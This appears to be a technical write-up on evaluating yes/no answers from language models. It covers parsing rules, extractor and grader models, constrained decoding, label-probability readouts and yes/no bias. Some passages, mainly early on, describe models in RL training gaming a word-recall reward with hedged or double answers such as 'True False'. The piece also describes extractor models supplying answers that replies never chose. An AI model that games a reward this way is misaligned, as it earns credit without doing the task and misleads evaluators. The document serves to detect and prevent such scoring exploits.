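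| log(reference words) / log(words written) | 0.61 | 0 | 68.05 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 68.39 |

All three stopped the overlong answers and lowered the score by less than a point. Lian and colleagues advise against the first, which they rank as the strictest, because it made the reward deteriorate during training. The other two scored almost the same, averaging 68.05 and 68.00 over three runs each.

Even the small drop in score may not be a real loss. The test used the same metric as the reward, so part of the 68.39 scored by the model without a penalty may come from lucky matches.

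On a yes/no benchmark, a word-recall reward with either of the first two multipliers would give "True False" 0.50. Picking the likelier label would earn at least that much on average, so the double answer would no longer have an advantage. The logarithmic version is the mildest for longer references but the harshest here, because the logarithm of 1 is 0 and any answer with two labels would get nothing. The penalty should count labels rather than words, as Lian and colleagues counted emotion words, so that "The answer is True." keeps its full reward.

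A penalty doesn't guarantee short answers on other tasks. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty scored 0.2 to 1.9 points lower on four sentiment datasets than an earlier version without reinforcement learning. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to the model writing nuanced emotion words where "positive" or "negative" would have been enough.

### Longer answers that are not extra guesses

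In all these studies, longer answers were a warning sign. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) checked what the extra words were. They trained SmolLM2-1.7B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. A second model, SanSi, saw the different answers that the first had written to a question and gave each a probability of being right. The reward was this probability, not recall or any other comparison with the reference answer. SanSi can run its layers up to eight times before it decides, and it is generally more accurate with more passes.

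Claude Sonnet 5.5 then graded the answers to 3,000 test questions as correct, partial, hedged or wrong. An answer was "hedged" if it gave several candidates and one of them was right.

| Measure | Before training | Trained with eight passes | Trained with one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded correct | 37.0% | 52.1% | 37.5% |
| Contains the reference answer | 34.5% | 49.7% | 38.5% |
| Exact match | 32.5% | 32.2% | 9.6% |
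| Word F1 | 39.5% | 47.3% | 29.1% |
| Average length in words | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.5 |

With eight passes, the model got many more questions right, but the exact-match score did not reflect the improvement. After training, 17.5% of the answers contained the reference answer plus further words, up from 2.0%. A typical example is "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the reference is "Dr. Socrates". The grader marked 95.6% of these longer answers as correct and only 1.2% as hedged. With every version of the reward, at most 0.7% of all answers were hedged.

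The extra words came partly from how Gan and colleagues grouped the answers. They treated two answers as the same option if the F1 between them was at least 0.8. Adding one word to a two-word answer gives exactly 0.8, so the longer and shorter versions got the same reward. This grouping wouldn't guarantee a double answer to a yes/no question the same reward as a single one, because "yes" and "yes no" have an F1 of only 0.67 and would count as separate options.

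The 0.7% figure leaves out unsuccessful hedges, because the grader marked a list of candidates as wrong if none of them was right. The reward also wasn't recall, so the model had less to gain from naming several candidates. A model trained on recall might hedge more often.

Half of the 3,000 test questions have an answer that is yes, no or one of two names in the question. The paper doesn't report hedging for these questions separately, but even if they accounted for every hedged answer, their hedging rate would be at most about 1.4%.

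Answers can get longer on average because they add detail, as in "Dr. Socrates (1935)", or because they list several guesses, so a training log should record both the length of the answers and the share that name more than one candidate. The F1 reward described in *Question Answering Rewards*, a documentation page for the training software AgentFly, also returns exact match, precision and recall, but not a count of candidates.

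## How to extract one answer from free text

A double answer scores under word recall because the program never has to decide which label the model chose. A parser makes that decision before the program compares anything with the reference answer. What it decides depends on its rule for replies that contain both labels, and five rules cover most of what evaluators do:

- Correct label anywhere: the reply is right if it contains the reference answer. On BoolQ this is word recall, and it extracts nothing.
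- First label: the parser takes the first "True" or "False" in the reply.
- Last label: it takes the last one.
- Marked label: it takes the label that follows a marker such as "Answer:", and the reply is invalid without one.
- Exactly one: it returns a label only if the reply contains just one of the two, however often. Otherwise the reply is invalid.

### The rules applied to the three fmeval replies

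The table applies each rule to the replies that model-4, model-5 and model-6 gave to the garlic and onion question. The reference answer is "True".

| Rule | Model-4 | Model-5 | Model-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label anywhere | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| First label | False, wrong | True, correct | False, wrong |
| Last label | False, wrong | False, wrong | True, correct |
| Marked label | False, wrong | True, correct | Invalid |
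| Exactly one | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

The first-label rule accepts only model-5's reply, and the last-label rule accepts only model-6's. Model-5 fails the last-label rule only because its reply continued with a stray "True False" after the answer. Model-6 passes it only because "True" came second. If model-6 wrote "False True" for every BoolQ question, its accuracy would be about 38% under the first-label rule and about 62% under the last-label rule, a 24-point difference due entirely to the parser.

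The exactly-one rule accepts none of the three, in line with the judgement of Schwöbel and colleagues, though it is hard on model-5.

HotpotQA's exact-match rule for yes/no questions, adapted to "True" and "False", would reject all three replies too. It would also reject "The answer is True.", which the exactly-one rule accepts.

### When the label and the explanation disagree

Model-4's explanation supports "True", but a parser that searches for labels extracts "False". A person grading the reply might mark it invalid or give credit for the explanation.

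For *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) asked people to extract answers from model replies. They told these annotators to mark a reply as having no valid answer if its reasoning contradicted its stated answer. Model-4's reply is invalid under that guideline.

The choice doesn't affect accuracy on this question as long as invalid replies score 0, because "False" is wrong anyway. It matters when the stated label is right and the explanation is wrong. Scoring the stated label is more practical for a yes/no benchmark. The model was asked for a label, and a program can find one reliably, whereas checking it against the explanation takes a person or another model. If contradictions seem common, an evaluator can count them in a sample and publish the count next to the accuracy.

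### fmeval's own parser

fmeval's function for parsing classification replies accepts any valid label it finds, but it doesn't translate between labels. If the valid labels are 0 and 1, a reply of "negative" becomes "unknown". A reply of "Yes" to a True/False question would also become "unknown". Users can supply their own function.

Schwöbel and colleagues do not say which label the function returns when a reply contains two. Such replies can occur on fmeval's own classification dataset, where one task is to predict a clothing review's rating from 1 to 5. A model that replies "4 out of 5" has named two valid labels. Users can check how the function would handle double answers to yes/no questions by running it on "True False" and "False True".

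A proposed change to fmeval by franluca (2023) shows part of the parser's code. The parser split the reply at spaces and looked for labels among the pieces. According to franluca, it missed many valid outputs because some models put no space around a line break. The change would make the parser split at line breaks too.

franluca, who wrote the replacement pattern, said it matches a line break or a run of spaces. But a plus sign inside square brackets is just a plus sign, so the pattern splits at every single space, line break or plus sign. This is harmless for "True" and "False". Still, parsing code needs a test even when it is one line long, and a reviewer who doubted the pattern had asked for one.

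### Finding the label in the text

How a parser searches for a label matters as much as which label it takes. The table compares three methods. The second splits the reply at spaces and leaves punctuation attached. The third searches for the label as a whole word, with no letter or digit directly before or after it.

| Text | Labels | Search for characters | Split at spaces | Whole words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
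| I do not know. | yes, no | no | None | None |
| False.Respond to the | True, False | False | None | False |
| False True, | True, False | Both | False | Both |
| That is not true | True, False | True | True | True |

Searching for a string of characters finds "no" inside other words. Splitting at spaces misses the opening answer in model-4's reply and turns model-6's double answer into a single one, because "True," with its comma doesn't match "True". A rule that accepts replies with exactly one answer would then read model-6's reply as "False". Whole-word matching handles the first three cases correctly.

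None of the methods handles negation. Reversing a label that follows "not" would give the right answer for "That is not true" but the wrong one for "It is not true that garlic and onion are unrelated", where the intended answer is "True". It is safer to treat a negated label as invalid and count how often it occurs.

The parser can also mistake an ordinary "no" in a sentence for the answer. If the question is whether two things are the same, "There is no difference" means yes, but the parser records it as no. It gets the same reply right when the question is whether they are different, but only by luck.

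### Removing what isn't the answer

Deleting a repeated prompt before parsing makes some invalid replies valid. Model-4's reply then contains only "False", so the exactly-one rule extracts that answer and the reply counts as wrong instead of invalid. Model-5's reply remains invalid because of the stray labels at the end.

A partial copy of the prompt is riskier than a complete one. If a length limit cuts off the copy between the prompt's "True" and its "False", the reply contains only "True", and the exactly-one rule counts that as an answer. A parser that deletes only complete copies would miss this case, so it should delete any long run of the prompt's words, even if the copy is incomplete.

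Cutting the reply at the end of its first line removes run-on text. In the *Inception* example from AWS, the evaluator needs only the first line. The cut has to come before any normalisation that removes line breaks. It should skip blank lines at the start, or a reply that opens with one will be empty after the cut. This method doesn't help with model-6, which wrote both labels together.

The same cut ruins replies from a model that reasons before it answers. The first-label rule is no better on these replies, and the exactly-one rule rejects any that mention both labels. The last-label rule usually works, but it reads "The answer is True, so the claim that they are unrelated is false" as False. A marker is more reliable than any of these rules. If the software returns the reasoning separately from the final answer, the parser should receive only the final answer.

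When a reply contains several answer markers, the right one to use depends on why the model repeated it. A model that reasons may write "Answer:" before a provisional answer and again before the final one, so the parser needs the last marker. A model that keeps generating after its answer may invent another question and answer that too, and then the last marker belongs to the wrong question. The parser can accept a reply with several markers if they all give the same label and treat it as invalid otherwise.

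### How often search patterns fail

Most evaluation software extracts answers with regular expressions, which are search patterns such as "The answer is" followed by a letter. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model's score can depend heavily on these patterns. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 80.3% with the evaluation framework LM Eval Harness, 77.0% with OpenCompass and 2.2% with UltraEval.

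xFinder was their alternative, a language model that reads the question, the permitted answers and the reply, and returns the answer that the reply gives. They fine-tuned 19 models on 26,900 examples. GPT-4 had labelled each example twice, and people relabelled the ones where its two labels differed, along with all the mathematics questions. The final test used 4,482 replies from eight models on 11 tasks that were not in the training data. The smallest xFinder, with 500 million parameters, extracted the right answer from 93.42% of the replies. The regular expressions in the best framework managed 74.38%.

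Yu and colleagues also measured how often each method correctly judged whether a reply was right, and xFinder scored 97.61%. This is higher than its extraction accuracy because an extraction error doesn't always change the verdict. If the correct answer is A, the model chose B and the parser extracts C, the reply is still marked wrong. But on a yes/no question, extracting the wrong label always changes the verdict, because there are only two labels.

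Molfese and colleagues tested both methods independently. They ran eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice benchmarks, using four kinds of prompt. Four annotators then extracted the answers from 1,000 replies to MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The annotators didn't know the correct answers or which model had written each reply. For the regular expressions, the team tuned 18 patterns on sample replies, then tried them in a fixed order until one matched.

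The next table shows how well each method agreed with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The paper multiplies kappa by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement. The last column shows the share of replies across the whole benchmark in which no pattern matched.

| Prompt | Regular expressions | xFinder (8 billion parameters) | Between annotators | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
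| No format given | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 | 5.5% |
| Reason first, then "Answer:" and a letter | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 | 8.2% |
| Only "Answer:" and a letter | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 0.6% |
| Five examples | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 0.8% |

Every method in the table worked on short replies, but when the model reasoned first, both automatic methods scored well below the annotators, even though the prompt had specified the exact form of the final answer. Size made little difference to xFinder on this test. The version with 500 million parameters scored 90.3 on the replies with reasoning, slightly above the larger one.

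These errors hid a benefit of reasoning on MMLU-Redux. When regular expressions extracted the answers, the models averaged 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% when they gave only a letter. When xFinder extracted them, the averages were 60.3% and 58.0%, a gain of 2.3 points with reasoning.

The errors also affected some models more than others. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B ranked fourth of the eight models when no format was given and regular expressions extracted the answers, with a score of 77.0%. It ranked first when xFinder extracted them, with 85.2%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.4% with both methods.

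Both studies mostly cover questions with more than two options, and their models are now old. A capable 2026 model will probably follow a format instruction more often. But "yes" and "no" appear in ordinary sentences far more often than a capital letter followed by a full stop, so a pattern that extracts letters well may do worse on yes/no labels.

### Using a model to extract or grade the answer

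xFinder's training included replies without a valid answer, and Yu and colleagues defined what those are. If a reply offers several candidates and no reasoning, it has no valid answer. If it does reason, the answer is the single one that comes after the reasoning. By this definition "False True" is invalid.

In practice xFinder often picked an answer anyway. In one example from the study by Molfese and colleagues, a model called all four statements about a cubic function correct. xFinder extracted A, the only true statement, so the reply would have got full marks despite endorsing every option.

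To measure this, the team built two sets of 1,000 invalid replies with help from Gemini 1.5 Flash and checked them by hand. In the first set, the reasoning supports one answer but the reply states another. In the second, the reply argues for several answers. The table shows the share that each xFinder model recognised as invalid.

| Type of reply | xFinder, 8 billion parameters | xFinder, 500 million parameters |
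|---|---|---|
| Reasoning contradicts the answer | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Several answers | 10.9% | 0.9% |

The first row partly reflects a disagreement about definitions. Yu and colleagues trained xFinder to return the answer stated after the reasoning, whether or not it follows from that reasoning, so it should return that answer. The second row is harder to justify, because a reply with arguments for two answers doesn't settle on either.

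In a simpler test, closer to the double answer, Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder the words "The correct option is:" followed by all the options. The smaller xFinder model picked one of them in 92% to 97% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and was correct about as often as random guessing would be. The larger model picked one in only 6% to 15% of cases, but those picks were correct 75% to 90% of the time, so it seems to have answered the question itself.

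The effect was stronger with other wording, such as a text that listed the options and said that one of them was correct and easy to identify. On the school science benchmark ARC-Challenge, the larger xFinder returned an option for 67.6% of these texts, and 82.3% of those options were correct. A model that wrote nothing else would therefore have scored about 56% without ever choosing an answer. A more capable extractor would have raised that score, because the extractor was choosing the answers.

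General-purpose graders have the same weakness in principle, since they too can answer many of the questions themselves. They were also less accurate than xFinder on ordinary replies in the 2024 comparison, where GPT-4 judged 84.2% correctly. Today's models are far better than GPT-4, but greater knowledge doesn't stop a grader from filling in a missing answer. A grader may also accept a hedged reply because its prompt allows it, as the earlier examples of lenient instructions show.

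One precaution is to withhold the question and the reference answer from the model that extracts the answer. If it sees only the reply and the two permitted labels, it can't work out the answer itself, though it may still guess from the topic. The drawback is that it can't interpret a reply such as "They are in the same family", which names no label and makes sense only alongside the question.

Rule-based parsing is still used for closed questions. *MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of biomedical images, tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It uses a fixed parser to score answers chosen from a list, and checks open-ended classifications for equivalent meaning. The same split suits BoolQ, where a parser can handle every reply that names one label and people or a grader can check the rest.

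### Counting invalid replies

Once the parser has marked a reply as invalid, the evaluator can count it as wrong or leave it out of the average. This choice can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model gives a clear label on 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 right, while another gives a clear label on all 100 and gets 75 right. The first model scores 54% if invalid replies count as wrong and 90% if they are left out, while the second scores 75% either way.

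Yu and colleagues argue for leaving some invalid replies out of the score. They think it unreasonable to count an irrelevant reply as an error, because the benchmark is meant to measure knowledge and reasoning, not just whether the model follows instructions. Counting invalid replies as wrong also rewards guessing. On a balanced yes/no benchmark, a model that guesses at random earns half a mark per question on average, while one that honestly answers "I don't know" earns nothing.

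Leaving out questions where the model gives no valid answer lets it improve its average by answering only the easy ones. It also hides some mistakes. In one example that Molfese and colleagues classify as irrelevant, the model miscalculates a probability as 0.91 and reports that none of the options matches.

Class recall is especially easy to distort by leaving out unreadable replies. franluca's proposed change would have computed precision and recall only over the replies that the parser could read. A model that correctly answered "Yes" to one question and gave unreadable replies to the rest would then have a recall of 1. To account for this, franluca also added the share of unreadable replies to the output. A reviewer asked to postpone the new score because the launch was close, and the 2024 paper on fmeval doesn't list it among the classification metrics.

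For a yes/no benchmark, counting invalid replies as wrong is the better default, provided that the report also gives the separate shares of correct, wrong and invalid replies. Readers who prefer to leave out the invalid replies can then recalculate the score. A model that always wrote "True False" would show up as 0% correct, 0% wrong and 100% invalid.

The reasons for invalidity are worth recording too, because some of them are the evaluator's fault. The annotators working with Molfese and colleagues found 58 invalid replies among the 1,000:

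| Reason | Replies |
|---|---|
| Conflicting answers or reasoning | 23 |
| Cut off at the limit of 512 tokens | 15 |
| Irrelevant, or no listed option chosen | 12 |
| Refusal | 6 |
| Letter and text of the option don't match | 2 |

Ten of the 15 truncated replies came from the prompt that asked for reasoning. A higher length limit would probably have turned many of them into ordinary answers. Conflicting answers are a model error that no parser setting will fix.

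A high invalid rate can also mean that the parser is broken, as UltraEval's 2.2% on GSM8K suggests. Before publishing, the evaluator should read some of the invalid replies and check whether a person could find an answer in them.

### Tests for a scorer

Testing a parser on a few made-up replies reveals most of these faults in minutes. The table lists six replies to the garlic and onion question and each rule's output under whole-word matching. The prompt is fmeval's, and the parser doesn't delete copies of it from the replies.

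| Test reply | Right output | First label | Last label | Marked label | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| The prompt alone | Invalid | True | False | Invalid | Invalid |
| True False | Invalid | True | False | Invalid | Invalid |
| False True | Invalid | False | True | Invalid | Invalid |
| True. Garlic and onion both belong to the genus Allium. | True | True | True | Invalid | True |
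| It may sound false, but the answer is True. | True | False | True | Invalid | Invalid |

No rule passes all six. The exactly-one rule fails only the last, and the evaluator can see that failure because the reply is counted as invalid. The first-label and last-label rules record double answers as ordinary labels, so the evaluator can't see them in the results. Exactly-one is therefore the best choice for short replies when the prompt doesn't ask for a marker.

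The marked-label rule rejects both correct answers here because neither contains "Answer:". The rule makes sense only if the prompt requires the marker, and then the second test has to be repeated with the new prompt. An instruction to finish with "Answer: True" or "Answer: False" contains both the marker and a label, so the rule can accept a copy of the instruction as an answer.

Each test should run twice, once with "True" as the reference answer and once with "False". A sound scorer never marks the same reply correct both times, but word recall does on the second, third, fourth and sixth tests. The InstructBLIP parser, which gave the same score as always answering yes, would have needed a different check. For a few of the model's real replies, that check would print the text the parser received next to the label it returned.

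## How to restrict what the model can answer

Besides parsing what the model wrote, an evaluator can restrict the answer in advance, which makes double answers and repeated prompts less likely or impossible. From weakest to strongest, the four common ways are to ask for one word, cut the reply short, let the model generate only the permitted labels, or skip generation and compare the labels' probabilities. The table shows what each does to three kinds of reply.

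| Restriction | Prompt repeated from the first word | Label, then repeated prompt | "False True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for one word | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| Stopping at a full stop or line break | Usually leaves no label | Leaves the label | No effect |
| Limit of one token | Leaves no label | Leaves the label | Leaves "False" |
| Permitted labels only | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
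| Comparing label probabilities | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

### Asking for one word

An instruction makes some replies more likely but doesn't prevent others, and how well it works depends on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes/no questions about what follows from sentences with "probably" or "might". Most models gave a clear label more than 98% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1 7B failed to do so on 61.5% of the questions. Qwen3-4B failed on up to 96%, so the team restricted its output to "Yes" or "No".

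An instruction such as "answer only True or False" also puts both labels in the prompt, so repeating it still earns full word recall.

### Stop strings and token limits

Using a full stop as the stop string would have cut off the repeated prompts from model-4 and model-5, but not the second label in model-6's "False True", which has no full stop or line break between the labels. Using a space would cut off the second label, but it would also return an empty reply from any model whose output starts with a space.

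Limiting the output to one token shortens "False True" to "False", if "False" is a single token for that model. On the garlic and onion question, where the reference answer is "True", this lowers word recall from 1 to 0 and F1 from 2/3 to 0. If the reference answer were "False", recall would stay at 1 and exact match would rise from 0 to 1.

The first-label rule gives the same scores as a one-token limit, but it keeps the full reply. Under the limit, the model never writes the second label, so nobody can count the double answers afterwards. The limit also cuts "The answer is True." to "The", which is invalid.

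Short limits do the most damage when a model needs to work out the answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with different limits:

| Token limit | Replies that reached the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

In a separate run with reasoning mode on and a 256-token limit, the model used all its tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%. Verma recommends reporting how many replies reach the limit. Nearly all replies reach a one-token limit, so the evaluator needs to run some questions without the limit to see what it removes.

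### Allowing only the permitted labels

In constrained decoding, a program controls which tokens the model can choose while it writes. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the first token of its answer:

| First token | Original probability | Probability under the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0 |
| False | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| True | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The program works as follows:

1. It sets the probability of every token that can't begin a permitted label to 0. Here that removes "The".
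2. It adds up the remaining probabilities, which gives 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50.
3. It divides each remaining probability by this total, so that they add up to 1.
4. The model chooses a token from the new probabilities.
5. The program repeats the process for the next token. Once the label is complete, it allows only the token that ends the reply.

The first step prevents the model from repeating the prompt, because no label begins with "Respond". The last step prevents a double answer, because the program doesn't allow "True" after "False", even if the model gives "True" a probability of 0.99.

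The constraint can also change the answer. Without it, a model that always picks the most likely token would start with "The" and might go on to write "The answer is True", but the constraint makes the same model write "False".

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that a constraint can't lower the chance of a correct answer if it permits that answer and the prompt, expected format and any earlier reasoning stay the same. In the example, the chance of "True" rises from 0.20 to 0.40. But the proof assumes that an answer in the wrong format is incorrect, so it doesn't apply if the evaluator's parser would have accepted "The answer is True."

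Labels that span several tokens can cause another problem, because the program checks only one token at a time. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, call this kind of decoding myopic. Suppose the only allowed labels are "supported" and "not supported", and the model gives "supported" a probability of 0.4, "not supported" 0.1 and "not enough information" 0.5. The first token is "not" with a probability of 0.6. If the model chooses it, the program forces "supported" to follow, and the output is the less likely of the two labels.

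Constraining the output slows generation more in some software than in others. Verma found that requiring JSON, a structured data format, slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 in a recent version of vLLM. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), constrained methods took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as plain prompting on GSM8K. The delay should matter less for a yes/no label, which is only a token or two. Availability can be a bigger obstacle, since only OpenAI's service, among the commercial ones Lee and colleagues tested, offered constraints for formats other than JSON. With the others, an evaluator can put the label in a JSON field that accepts only two values.

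### Whether constraints lower accuracy

Experiments from 2026 disagree about this. Most of them used mathematics, puzzles or structured data, so they apply only indirectly to yes/no questions.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found large losses in accuracy across three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, though one of them, SmolLM2, became more accurate. When the prompt asked for JSON, 61.5% of replies had the right format and 19.7% had the right answer. When the decoder enforced a format with room only for the answer, all replies had the right format but 11.0% had the right answer.

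Accuracy on one of Ray's tasks, a true/false logic problem, fell from 36.8% to 33.3%, and both figures are below the 50% expected from a coin flip. The answer is true whenever at least one of two given statements is true, so always answering "true" would get about 75% if the statements were random. The constraint made the replies readable, but the models still couldn't do the task.

Lee and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy loss to the prompt. In six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models they tested showed little or no loss from the request alone. Enforcing JSON didn't lower those three models' accuracy much either, but enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score by 59.4 points.

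The next table shows some of the largest differences between studies. Each row compares results with and without the constraint, keeping the format requested in the prompt the same.

| Study | Model and task | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Verma | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Ray | Qwen2.5-1.5B, calendar entries | 91.5% | 48.0% |
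| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, joining last letters | 60.7% | 66.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, joining last letters | 86.8% | 89.9% |

The prompt and unreadable replies are unlikely to explain Ray's calendar result, because every reply had the right format in both conditions. Almost all the errors under the constraint were wrong meeting lengths, such as 180 minutes instead of 30.

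The gains Nguyen and colleagues found may not carry over to yes/no questions. Their models reasoned freely first and then had to give an answer of exactly four letters, which ruled out many wrong answers. A yes/no constraint has to allow both labels, so it can't rule out the wrong one.

The studies agree more on the remedy, which is to let the model work out its answer before restricting its output. When Lee and colleagues had the open-weight models answer freely and reformat their answers in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two.

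### Comparing label probabilities

The strictest method is a readout, which generates no text and picks the label with the higher probability. It gives the same answer as constrained decoding if both labels are single tokens and decoding always picks the most likely token.

*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1:

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Rescaling the two labels' probabilities to sum to 1 hides how likely the model was to give either label. Probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.60 and 0.40, but so do 0.003 and 0.002. In the second case, the model would almost certainly have written something else. Publishing the sum of the two probabilities before rescaling would show the difference.

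The program also needs a list of which spellings to count. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) adds up the scores for several forms of each label, including versions with a leading space or a full stop. Some of these strings begin with the same tokens, so the total is a relative score, not a true probability. The POPE audit showed that choosing the wrong tokens can ruin the result.

Even with the right tokens, the more probable label may not be the answer the model would have written. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared models' most probable first-token labels with their written answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama-2-7B, which scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% by first-token probability. For Mixtral, they differed on 9.0% of questions, and the scores were almost equal. *Look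 at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers generally scored better.

These are old models, but the problem can still occur. Verma got 77.2% on MMLU from Qwen3-14B's written answers and 21.1% from label probabilities, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The program had read the probabilities at a position before the model's answer. With a different prompt format, label probabilities gave 75.8%.

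A forced choice also hides refusals. Llama-2-7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, but the first-token method still recorded an answer to each. The score therefore measures which label the model favours when forced to choose, not how often it would have answered.

Commercial services may not provide the token probabilities this method needs, or may provide them only for the few most likely tokens, which might not include both labels. The model also answers without reasoning unless it writes its reasoning first.

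### Bias towards yes or no

A clean yes or no can still reflect a model's preference for one of the words. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, CogSci 2025) measured this preference in 16 open-weight models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. It compared label probabilities on two sets of about 2,100 questions each, with equal numbers of yes and no answers. One set, COMPS-YNQ, asks about general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other, EWoK-YNQ, gives a sentence of context before each question.

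Bias here is the number of yes answers minus the number of no answers, divided by the number of questions. It ranges from −1 (always no) to +1 (always yes). With no examples in the prompt, all four model families answered yes more often than no on COMPS-YNQ, but MPT, Qwen and OLMo answered no more often on EWoK-YNQ. Models trained to follow instructions were less biased on average.

Bhatt and Ivanova tried two corrections. The "generic" one measures the model's preference for each label when there is no question and subtracts it from the scores. The "specific" one uses 80% of the questions to correct the other 20%, and rotates the groups until every question has a corrected answer:

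1. Calculate the average log-probability of yes and of no over the 80%.
2. Let *c* be half the difference, yes minus no.
3. On each remaining question, subtract *c* from the yes score and add it to the no score.
4. Choose the label with the higher score.

For example, if the averages are −1 for yes and −2 for no, *c* is 0.5. A question's scores of −1.2 for yes and −1.5 for no become −1.7 and −1.0, so the answer switches to no. The paper's text reverses the signs in step 3, which would double the bias instead of removing it.

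This table shows the relative changes in average bias and accuracy. A bias change of −100% means the correction removed the bias, and a lower value means the correction reversed it.

| Questions and prompt | Bias, generic | Bias, specific | Accuracy, generic | Accuracy, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPS-YNQ, no examples | −150.9% | −101.7% | −13.1% | +1.4% |
| EWoK-YNQ, no examples | −136.0% | −90.6% | −6.1% | +2.1% |
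| COMPS-YNQ, two examples | −55.8% | −93.2% | +2.1% | +7.2% |
| EWoK-YNQ, two examples | −207.8% | −106.1% | −0.9% | +5.3% |

The specific correction worked much better. It doesn't need the reference answers, but it assumes that half of them are yes. On BoolQ, where 62% are yes, it could make a good model answer no too often, so the evaluator would need to balance the questions first.

Newer models can be biased too. Hasan and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer was yes and on those whose correct answer was no, and reported the lower figure. Always giving the same answer scores 0, and guessing at random scores 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models beat 0.5, including Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.57. Qwen3-0.6B answered 54.8% of the questions correctly but scored 0.095 because it nearly always answered yes.

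Some of the questions were confusing, such as those beginning "Does it not follow that". But even when the team left out all the negated questions, only ten models beat 0.5. The team had also switched off reasoning where it could, so the models might do better with reasoning on.

### Testing whether the answer depends on the image

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, tested whether yes/no answers about medical images depend on the image. They kept each question the same and removed the image, replaced it with a black one, or swapped it for a random image from the same dataset. The table shows averages across seven models and three datasets. Confidence is the probability of the chosen label, and agreement is the share of answers that matched those given with the real image.

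| Input | Accuracy | Confidence | Yes-rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 0.762 | 0.871 | 0.487 | 1.000 |
| No image | 0.544 | 0.790 | 0.496 | 0.604 |
| Black image | 0.540 | 0.794 | 0.304 | 0.573 |
| Random image | 0.560 | 0.901 | 0.294 | 0.619 |

Accuracy fell by about 20 points in every case, so the models did use the images. But their confidence stayed high, and was highest with the wrong image. Wu and colleagues also emphasise that around 60% of the answers stayed the same, but unrelated answers with these yes-rates would agree about half the time.

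The restricted format may explain part of the confidence. A model that can only answer yes or no can't object to the image. Two Qwen3-VL models usually did object when Hong and Quan gave them black images.

Wu and colleagues used the same idea to predict which answers were wrong. They measured how the probabilities of yes and no changed when they removed the image, blacked it out, blurred it or added noise, and trained a simple statistical model on those changes. It ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one 73.6% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the best method based on repeated sampling, which misses errors that appear in every sample. Wu and colleagues caution that a black or blurred image can itself influence the answer, so the test doesn't prove what caused the original answer.

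### Two ways to report a restricted answer

The first protocol lets the model reason freely and then asks for its answer in a separate field that accepts only the permitted labels. The program scores only that field, so repeating the question or mentioning both labels in the reasoning doesn't affect the score. Nguyen and colleagues tested two versions. Using a second call to a model to get the label nearly doubled the number of tokens, while switching on the constraint at the end of the same reply added fewer than 15 tokens.

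This protocol measures how often the model is right when it can reason first but must then answer yes or no. Its weakness is that the field always contains a label, even if the reasoning was cut off or reached no conclusion. Adding "undecided" as a third permitted value would let the evaluator count some of those cases as invalid.

In the second protocol, the evaluator asks every question twice, once with a restricted answer and once in free text, and reports the restricted accuracy next to the share of free-text replies that contain one clear label. The restricted accuracy measures how well the model chooses between the labels when it must pick one, and the share of clear replies shows how often it would give a usable answer in ordinary use.

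If the restricted accuracy is 80% and 60% of the free-text replies are valid, the model's free-text accuracy isn't necessarily 48%, the product of the two. The valid replies may be to easier questions, and their labels may differ from the ones the model gives when its answers are restricted. The evaluator should therefore also report how many of the valid replies are correct.

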